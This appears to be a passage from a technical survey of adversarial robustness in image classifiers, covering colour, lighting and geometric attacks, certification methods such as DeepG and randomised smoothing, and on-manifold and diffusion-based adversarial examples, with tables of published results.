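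| l_∞ noise (TRADES) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 5.7% |

The noise-trained network withstood recolouring better than the network trained on recolouring. Training against the combined attack helped very little, perhaps because that attack has more parameters to optimise and ran for only 100 steps in training, compared with 300 in testing. Using fewer steps in testing made the TRADES network look more robust. Its accuracy under CIELUV recolouring was 64.8% with 100 steps, 5.6 points higher than with 300.

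Discarding colour does not stop ReColorAdv, because the attack can still change how light each colour is. A network that converted every image to greyscale kept 4.1% accuracy under the attack. An adversarially trained greyscale network reached 38.9%, below the 45.8% of its colour counterpart.

### How far norm-ball robustness carries over

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* with a larger network and longer training. This time the network trained on recolouring did best under recolouring.

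| Trained against | Unaltered | l_∞ noise | ReColorAdv | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| l_∞ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 4.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 8.5% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv, double the bound | 92.0% | 12.5% | 81.2% | 0.3% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 53.9% |

Norm-ball robustness can therefore transfer to changes outside the ball. Noise training raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from almost nothing to 54.5%, which was higher than the same network's accuracy under the noise it had trained on. Under StAdv, accuracy rose by less than five points. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, where the l_∞-trained network's accuracy was 37.5% under ReColorAdv and 4.6% under StAdv.

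The most likely explanation is that the sets of permitted images overlap. Every recolouring that changes no channel by more than 8/255 lies inside the l_∞ ball, so noise training covers it. The rest of ReColorAdv's range is not far outside the ball. At the RGB cap of 0.1, the sky-blue pixel's hue can change by up to 12 degrees, compared with just under 4 degrees inside the ball and any angle in Hosseini and Poovendran's attack. A warp, by contrast, can move a sharp edge, which takes the image far outside the ball. Laidlaw and Feizi give a related reason, that noise and recolouring both change each pixel in place, while StAdv moves features from one pixel to another.

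Overlap also explains the poor transfer in the other direction. Noise can brighten one pixel and darken a neighbour of nearly the same colour, which a smooth colour function cannot do. Recolourings therefore make up only a small part of the norm ball, and the network trained on them had 8.5% accuracy under noise. Doubling the recolouring bound in training raised accuracy against recolourings at the original bound to 81.2%, but raised accuracy against noise by only four percentage points.

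If this account is right, the size of the colour shift explains the gap between 54.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv and 8.4% under unlimited hue shifts. But the two figures come from different networks and different searches, and none of these studies tested the account directly by varying the angle of a hue shift on a fixed network. Distance from the norm ball cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy either, because the RGB version of ReColorAdv can move a channel three times as far as the training noise did, yet it lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by only ten points.

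### Whether people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original and an altered photograph for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Participants called 42% of ReColorAdv pairs different at the usual bound of 0.06, and 14% at half that bound. At the usual bound, the changes were about as noticeable as l_∞ noise of 8/255 on the same kind of photographs (39%). Participants called only 4% of identical pairs different.

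Later colour attacks alter parts of a picture separately so that the result looks natural. cAdv steers a network that colours black-and-white photographs, and *Natural Color Fool* (2022) recolours each region with colours drawn from a library of realistic ones. In *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues tested both attacks and the hue and saturation shift on an ImageNet network trained against l_∞ noise. Participants rated images one at a time from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

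| Attack | Images that fooled the network | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

People spotted all three easily. Participants did not name the objects, so the ratings do not show whether anyone would have mislabelled them, which is what matters for an adversarial example. The hue shift's low success rate is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 result, because Fazlija and colleagues kept only single-object photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence.

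### Colour and lighting in current models

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 multimodal models on images with the hue rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each rotation was applied to the whole image, the object the question was about, or the largest unrelated region, giving nine recoloured versions of each of 493 images. The test used only questions whose answers do not depend on colour. A model's score was the share of images for which it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 70.7% and the best model, InternVL2.5-78B, 86.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9%.

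Scores rose with size, from 52.3% for the smallest InternVL2.5 model to 86.2% for the largest. Part of that rise may reflect better accuracy on the original images, since a wrong answer there also counts as a failure. Even so, 86% on ten versions of a picture, most of them far outside any usual norm ball, is much higher than the single-digit accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks. But three fixed angles are a much weaker search than 1,000 random trials.

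Real lighting is harder to model because its effect on a pixel depends on position as well as colour. A lamp brightens the red pixels near it and leaves equally red pixels in the far corner dark, so the result falls outside ReColorAdv's threat model as well as the norm ball. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, described a scene's lighting by three light sources, each with a position, a brightness and a radius, and had an image generator redraw the photograph under that light. They used an evolutionary search to search for the arrangement that most damaged the performance of versions of CLIP, a type of network that matches images with text labels.

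| Model (300 photographs) | Original light | Random relighting | Worst relighting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

Some of this loss may come from the redrawing itself. GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 out of 4 for naturalness and the worst relit images about 2.1. Liu and colleagues do not report checking whether people could still name the objects.

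In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) attacked models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction by searching over a spotlight's colour, intensity, height and beam angle. In simulation, the SmolVLA model completed 58% to 89% of tasks in normal light, depending on the set of tasks, and none under the worst spotlight. Training with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness restored nearly all of the lost performance.

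With that defence, the model did equally well on greyscale images, so it had evidently stopped using colour. This drawback did not show up in the standard tasks because they rarely require telling two objects apart by colour. Watanabe and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed, with the cameras' automatic white balance switched on.

| Training of SmolVLA | Normal light | Spotlight |
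|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, hue left alone | 95.0% | 88.8% |

After training with random hues, the robot did about as well as if it had picked a ball at random, and 90% of its failures in normal light came from grasping the wrong one. A colour change is a fair test only if the right answer stays the same, and the hue shifts broke that condition. Training without hue shifts fixed the problem for SmolVLA. A second model, π0.5, often confused the two colours before any defence was applied, and its success rate in normal light was 51.3% after the same training.

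## Guarantees over a range of transformations

A certificate for a classifier f and an image x is a proof that f gives the same answer on every transformed version of x in a stated range, such as every rotation of up to 10 degrees or every brightness shift of up to 0.4. A failed attack proves this only if it tested every version in the range, which is possible for whole-pixel shifts but not for a continuous range of angles.

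Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method finds a proof of robustness. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified 63.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, and its attacks reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 69.2%, so the true figure for those images is between the two. The classifier may still be robust on an image without a certificate, because the proof method may be too coarse to show it.

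### Bounding every pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that computes bounds on each pixel's value as the image rotates, then carries those bounds through the network. An older method recorded only each pixel's lowest and highest value over the whole range of angles. That treats pixels as independent, so it also admits images in which one pixel has its value at 3 degrees and its neighbour has its value at 9. DeepG's bounds are linear functions of the angle, so the bounds on all pixels depend on the same rotation.

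Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees):

1. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays on or below all five points and is closest to them on average, 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. The line may still be too high between the samples. It is certainly too high at φ = 0, where it gives 1.07 although no pixel can exceed 1. To bound the worst error, DeepG computes a limit on how fast the error can change with the angle (a Lipschitz constant). The error at the middle of an interval, plus this limit times half the interval's width, bounds the error everywhere in the interval. DeepG keeps splitting intervals until the bound is within a tolerance of 0.02, and arrives at 0.08.
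3. DeepG lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the pixel's true value at every angle in the range. The upper line comes from the same procedure.

A separate program, the verifier, then works through the network layer by layer. It computes linear limits for weighted sums of pixels directly from the pixels' own limits, and encloses each nonlinear unit between two more straight lines. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Each enclosure loosens the limits, so DeepG usually divides the range of angles into short intervals and verifies each one separately.

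On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 28.4% for the older method. The network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, so the certified share of all images was about 62.5%. On MNIST, with shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction, including fractions of a pixel, DeepG certified 77.0% of correctly classified images and the older method certified none. Larger networks took much longer. One with 312,000 neurons needed 528 seconds per image for rotations of just 2 degrees.

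Training inside a norm ball helps with these proofs, even though it does little for geometric robustness by itself. In the MNIST shift experiment, random attacks fooled a standard network on 52% of images and a noise-trained one on 45.5%. Training on randomly shifted images cut the attack success rate to 4%, but DeepG could certify only 46.5% of images. Adding noise training to the random shifts raised the certified share to 77.0%. The slack around the transformed images acts like small pixel noise, which the noise-trained network is trained to handle.

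### Faster proofs and new transformations

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced each single line with several joined segments and settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. Super-DeepG, from *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), kept the single lines but replaced the linear program and the repeated splitting with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. With matched settings, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image instead of 211. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65%, and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds instead of 2,390. Some of this speedup comes from hardware, because the original DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

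The extra speed also makes it feasible to certify larger images. On a network with no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image. Each of these tests used only 100 images.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the approach to movements of the camera in three dimensions. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a mapping that has an exact formula in terms of the camera's position and angles. Their method bounds pixel values under that formula up to 89% faster than the method of Batten and colleagues, with bounds up to 7% tighter. It revealed weaknesses in standard benchmark networks and in a classifier for airport runways. The proofs suit road signs, runways and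 other nearly flat scenes, because a moving camera sees nearer objects shift against the background and sometimes hide it. (If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula is exact for any scene.)

For colour, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) placed extra layers in front of the network that change the image's hue, saturation, lightness, brightness or contrast. A verifier designed for norm balls can then treat the colour parameter as its input. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, scaled verification of these five changes to ImageNet by splitting the range into steps and using the time taken by earlier steps to choose the size of the next. Within a 90-minute limit, their method verified 96% of the largest provable ranges, in 29 minutes on average, while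 existing splitting methods verified 73% in 58 minutes.

### Voting over random transformations

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that a proof becomes easy. The smoothed classifier g transforms the input many times with random parameters, runs f on every copy and outputs the most common label. Earlier work added random noise to the pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the method to parameters such as an angle. Suppose the parameters come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and f outputs the leading label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g's answer stays the same for every parameter smaller in size than

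r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The other labels together have probability at most 1 − p_A, so setting p_B = 1 − p_A is always safe and simplifies the formula to r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

A brightness shift adds the same number b to every pixel. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.4 and 100,000 random copies per image. Suppose f labels 90,300 of the copies of one photograph "dog". A standard statistical test then shows, with 99.9% confidence, that f gives a random copy that label with probability at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, the radius is r = 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51, about 16 times the usual l_∞ radius of 8/255. No brightness shift smaller than 0.51 in either direction can change g's prediction.

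The formula can be checked in this case. If an adversary brightens the photograph by δ, the total shift in f's input follows a normal distribution centred on δ instead of 0. In the worst case for the defender, f outputs "dog" for every total shift below some threshold t and for none above it. For "dog" to have probability 0.90 before the attack, t must be 0.51. After the attack, the probability of "dog" is Φ((t − δ)/0.4), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than t.

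The certificate applies to g, so the deployed system must also use the vote. Unlike DeepG's proofs, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, here 0.1%, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample.

### Why rotations need an error bound

The brightness argument depends on two shifts adding exactly, so that (x + δ) + b = x + (δ + b). Even this equality fails if the software clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.8 that goes up by 0.4 and back down by 0.4 ends at 0.6, because clipping discards the 0.2 above 1. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without clipping, so their guarantee does not automatically cover an overexposed photograph.

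Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a different image from rotating it once by 30, because the software interpolates at each rotation. Shifts have the same problem. For example, shifting the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and repeating the shift gives (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), while a single shift by a whole pixel gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The l_2 distance between the two results is 0.61, more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Rotation also cuts off the corners, which a second rotation cannot restore. Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both black out the area outside a central circle, which removes most of the cropping problem but not the interpolation error.

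Fischer and colleagues bound by E the l_2 distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. They then smooth the classifier f with pixel noise so that its answer cannot change within distance E, and take a vote over random angles. On CIFAR-10, E was 0.55 and certified accuracy at 30 degrees was 25%. Each image required three million classifications (15,000 noisy copies at each of 200 random angles), which took 351 seconds. On ImageNet, bounding the error over all angles took too long, so they sampled ten angles instead. The resulting certificates hold only against random attacks.

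Li and colleagues choose a few hundred evenly spaced angles and, at each one, use pixel noise rather than a vote over angles to certify an l_2 ball around the rotated image. If the balls cover every image at the angles in between, the whole range is certified. They check this by measuring distances at many finer angles and using a Lipschitz constant to bound the distances at the angles between those. The finer angles require no classification, so with 556 coarse angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, the method needs 556 votes instead of about 111,000.

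| Range of changes | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 42.6% |
| Brightness, ±0.4 | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness, ±0.4, with contrast, ±40% | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 21.4% |
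| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 on ImageNet. The guarantee for brightness reduces accuracy by almost nothing. For rotation on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered photographs was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network, because the pixel noise that absorbs the interpolation error also hides detail. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 training, which offers no proof, kept 52.8% accuracy under a grid search that included shifts as well as rotations. A developer who needs good average performance would probably prefer that defence, but the certificate is worth the lost accuracy where someone must rule out errors at every angle in the range.

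Most of these certificates are also computed from the original test image. If the change stays within a norm ball, a defender who has only the altered image can prove that the answer is the same everywhere within that radius, including at the original. This argument fails for rotations, because turning a rotated image back does not recover the original exactly. Fischer and colleagues got around this with a bound on the error that holds for nearly all images. Given only rotated versions of 100 MNIST digits, they certified for 91 of them that the answer was correct and the same as for the original.

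### Changes outside the named family

A certificate covers only the family of changes in its statement, and combining two families requires a new proof. Li and colleagues' certified accuracy for 30-degree rotations on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.6% to 61.4% when they also allowed brightness shifts of up to 0.2. Adding l_2 noise of 0.05, a tenth of the usual radius, lowered it to 55.2%. Their classifier for combined blur, shift, brightness and contrast did better than an ordinary network on images with severe fog, snow and similar corruptions (67.4% against 53.9% on CIFAR-10), but none of its certificates cover those corruptions.

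Many realistic changes cannot be described by a formula with a few parameters. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives weather and facial features as examples, and uses text prompts to define such changes for models that link images with text. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the directions of natural variation from the 500 training images nearest to the input, and adds more noise along directions in which those images differ more. At a noise setting of 0.5, this method's certified accuracy for detecting smiles in celebrity photographs was 92%, compared with 45% for equal noise in all directions.

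The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two cases, and an image counts as certified however small its radius. The proof also assumes that the noise keeps the shape it has at the original image. A deployed system receives only the altered image and would estimate the shape from that image's neighbours, getting a different result, so the guarantee does not cover the vote the system would take.

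## On-manifold changes and generated images

A generative model can learn from examples the kinds of variation that no short formula describes. Attacks that use such models are designed to stay on the data manifold, the set of images that the data distribution can produce. Almost every combination of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image gives visual static, and the manifold consists of the exceptions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways.

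An on-manifold change keeps the image within this set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image x′ that the classifier f gets wrong although the original label y is still the most probable one under the data distribution:

f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′.

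Finding one takes an encoder, which compresses the image x into a short list of numbers z (its latent code), and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. The attack follows the gradient in the code instead of in the pixels:

maximise over ζ: loss( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with ‖ζ‖_∞ ≤ η.

The threat model N(x) is the set of all images the decoder produces from codes within η of z. These codes form a norm ball, and a small step within it can remove the tail of a handwritten 8. A decoder rarely reproduces x exactly, so N(x) may not contain x unless the evaluator adds it.

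### Images made from scratch

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples without reference to an original image. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image that people assign to one class and the classifier to another. Without an original x there is no set N(x), so robust accuracy on a list of test images no longer applies.

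The attack uses a trained generator g(z, y), which produces an image of class y from a code z. It starts from a random code z⁰ and minimises a sum of three terms. The first falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second penalises codes far from z⁰, which keeps the results varied. The third rewards images that a second classifier still recognises as y. Five online workers labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

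Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that were certified within a norm ball. The stronger one had certificates for 94.2% of test images at a radius of 0.1. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 images per digit that it misclassified. People gave the intended label to 88.8% of the images made against the stronger classifier and 86.6% of those made against the other. The certificates remained valid because they cover only the neighbourhood of existing images. These percentages measure how often the generator kept the intended label, not how common such errors are. Such images were also rather specific to their target, as five other MNIST classifiers kept 77% to 95% accuracy on those made against one adversarially trained network.

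*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on the same terms. A defender submits a classifier that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" and must classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers have full access to the code and weights and may submit any picture. One confident error breaks the defence, provided every human judge agrees that the picture is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize.

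### Whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold

To answer this, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. The dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90 degrees. The program that draws the letters is a perfect decoder, which takes as input a code made up of the letter, the typeface and six transformation parameters. For handwritten digits (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. This model learns an encoder and a decoder together by reconstructing images, while another network is trained to distinguish the decoder's output from real pictures.

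They then made ordinary adversarial examples with l_∞ noise of up to 0.3 and measured how far each was from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched for the transformation of the same letter and typeface closest to the adversarial example. Across 4,377 examples, the closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat space through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours, much as Niazi and colleagues do for their certificates. The 3,837 ordinary examples were again about one perturbation length from the manifold, while 667 on-manifold examples were closer.

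The perturbations thus leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, but geometry alone predicts most of this. A FONTS image has 784 pixels and only six transformation parameters, so a small random perturbation would also end up more than 99% of its own length away from the manifold, or about 97% for the 50-dimensional approximation. The measurements show that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they do so more than random noise does. Stutz and colleagues support that stronger claim with a theoretical argument that a well-trained network's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold, so the gradient can only point away from it.

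Salvatore and colleagues studied how networks classify images off the natural-image manifold. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a standard CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident in a chosen class. By one measure, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of the class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any image, which would explain why a short step off the manifold is enough to change the label. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these regions had fewer dimensions. The method probably accounts for some of the 3,060 dimensions, since each search starts from different noise and stops as soon as the network is confident.

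### Robustness on the manifold and generalisation

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, though these were harder to find. On FONTS, these examples are letters at another angle, size or position. The rotation attacks of Engstrom and colleagues are therefore on-manifold wherever the data include tilted objects. On the learned manifolds, the attack thickened strokes or removed the collar of a pullover.

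Their boldest claim is that robustness to such examples is just generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images from the same distribution. The argument runs as follows:

1. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data distribution can produce, with its label intact.
2. The classifier gets it wrong.
3. A generalisation error is a wrong answer on an image that the data distribution can produce.
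4. Every on-manifold adversarial example is therefore a generalisation error, and a classifier that generalises better is more robust to them.

The first half of the conclusion follows from the definitions, but the second half needs evidence. Test error is the probability that a randomly drawn image is misclassified, while robustness depends on how far an image is from the nearest error. Errors could therefore be very rare and still lie close to every image.

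Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. The on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell. This relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were less faithful. It also held for other network designs. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error, especially when there were few training images. This benefit nearly vanished on Fashion-MNIST, but training on the worst-case shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image restored it and worked better than training on random transformations.

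### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the link between error and distance at far lower error rates. Their classifier predicts whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. The data manifold is therefore known exactly, and the attack moves each point only along its own sphere, so the true label cannot change.

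A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A network can therefore have a test error too small to measure and still have an on-manifold adversarial example near almost every input, so on-manifold robustness and generalisation are different quantities.

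They are still related. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from other points is a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the points reaches almost that far. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million allows 0.21. Doubling the distance thus requires ten thousand times fewer errors. The networks they trained came close to this limit, whatever their design.

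Only perfect generalisation removes the adversarial examples. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, generalised perfectly with unlimited training data. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million samples, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its 500 axes.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that the spheres are not an inherently hard problem. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore separates the spheres. This gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data, so the difficulty lies in what standard networks learn.

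Robustness may also be less tightly tied to accuracy for real images than for the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits at an average l_2 distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7% test error, the average distance was only 1.3. On this dataset, a classifier could in principle become far more robust to pixel changes without becoming more accurate.

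### What a learned decoder misses

Outside such artificial datasets, an on-manifold attack relies on a decoder that cannot produce every image on the true manifold, so the attack cannot find errors among the images the decoder leaves out. The decoder also produces images that are not on the manifold. For example, most of the on-manifold examples for CelebA were not very realistic. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness to natural variation.

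Labeling the images correctly is the harder problem. Stutz and colleagues used a separate decoder for each class, and in effect assumed that every image the decoder for "5" generates is a 5. This assumption is risky. In the votes that Song and colleagues collected, people rejected 11% and 13% of the images made against the two certified classifiers, and 43% and 52% of those for the digit 1. The search makes wrong labels more likely, because an easy way to make a classifier output "7" is to generate an image that really has turned into a 7.

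With a single decoder for all classes, Stutz and colleagues cut the search radius from 0.3 to 0.1, but some examples still changed their true label. Training on them made generalisation slightly worse. The true label can change even on FONTS, since an H turned by 90 degrees looks like an I with serifs. Counting such examples as classifier errors makes measured robustness too low. They seem unlikely to have produced the relationship with test error on FONTS, where the decoder is exact and most letters stay recognisable.

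### Ordinary robustness and accuracy

The last of the four claims concerns ordinary adversarial examples, which leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found that, for a fixed network design and training method, more training data lowered test error and left the success rate of l_∞ attacks almost unchanged, whereas some researchers had argued that robustness to these examples must come at the expense of accuracy.

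This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attacks on fully connected networks without adversarial training succeeded close to 100% of the time at every level of test error, so those rates could hardly rise. Attacks limited in l_2, and attacks made on one network and tried on another, succeeded less often and mostly gave the same result. On FONTS, a network trained adversarially needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

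Stutz and colleagues also dispute the theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had proved that no classifier could be both accurate and robust on a certain artificial dataset. In a simplified version, one feature agrees with the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and the other is normally distributed around +3 or −3, depending on the label. The adversary may shift the second feature by 6, which turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. This most probably changes the true label, so the result is not an adversarial example by Stutz and colleagues' definition.

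### Training on both kinds of example

If ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold and others lie on it, a defender may need to train against both. To test this, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained the image generator StyleGAN on photographs in ten classes. They then replaced each photograph with the closest image the generator could produce, so that every image in the dataset lay exactly on a known manifold. Dual-manifold training minimises the sum of two worst-case losses for each image, one over l_∞ noise of up to 4/255 and the other over changes of up to 0.02 in the image's latent code.

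| Trained on | Unaltered | l_∞ noise | On-manifold attack | Fog | l_2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| l_∞ noise | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| On-manifold changes, one-step attack | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| On-manifold changes, five-step attack | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 51.4% |

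Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. Training on both kept nearly all the robustness to l_∞ noise, raised accuracy on unaltered images, and did best against fog and l_2 noise, which none of the networks had trained on. It also did better under fog on the original photographs, with 36.3% accuracy compared with 23.3% for noise training. The network trained on both is still fragile, because its union accuracy under l_∞ noise and the on-manifold attack cannot exceed 20.5%.

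The two on-manifold defences are also evidence against equating on-manifold robustness with generalisation. Training with the five-step attack produced a more robust but less accurate network than training with the one-step attack. The relationship Stutz and colleagues found holds when the amount of data varies and the training method stays fixed, but it does not necessarily hold across methods.

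### Attacks with diffusion models

Most recent generative attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Defenders also use these models to clean inputs before classification. DiffAttack was the first diffusion-based attack, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026). DiffAttack runs the denoising steps backwards to find a photograph's latent code, then changes the code to raise the classifier's loss. Another term in its objective keeps the diffusion model's attention maps, which track the picture's layout, close to their original state. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the denoising and directly optimises the latent code used by the diffusion model's encoder and decoder.

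Other attacks change the image while it is being generated. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds a push towards the wrong label after each denoising step and blends in a reference image. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes AdvDiff as also steering the denoising with the classifier's gradient, and NatADiff as steering it towards images that share features of the true and the wrong class. Because NatADiff aims for images that resemble both classes, it is especially important to check that its images still belong to the true class.

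Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on unrestricted attacks do not evaluate image quality at all, and that others rely on automatic scores that predict human judgement poorly. They tested three diffusion attacks in the same way as the colour attacks, on the same noise-trained ImageNet network, with 50 participants for each attack. Among these, AdvPP samples images that fool the classifier and stay close in meaning to the original, and ACA searches along the manifold learned by a diffusion model. Participants again rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

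| Attack | Images that fooled the network | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

No attack came near the 0.2-point margin within which Fazlija and colleagues would count altered and real images as equivalent. The least visible attack also rarely worked. ACA tended to produce a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original, with the main object drawn abstractly. GPT-4o could not replace human raters, as it flagged 89% of DiffAttack's images but only 29% of AdvPP's. Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires that people give the altered image its original label, but here too the participants did not name the objects.

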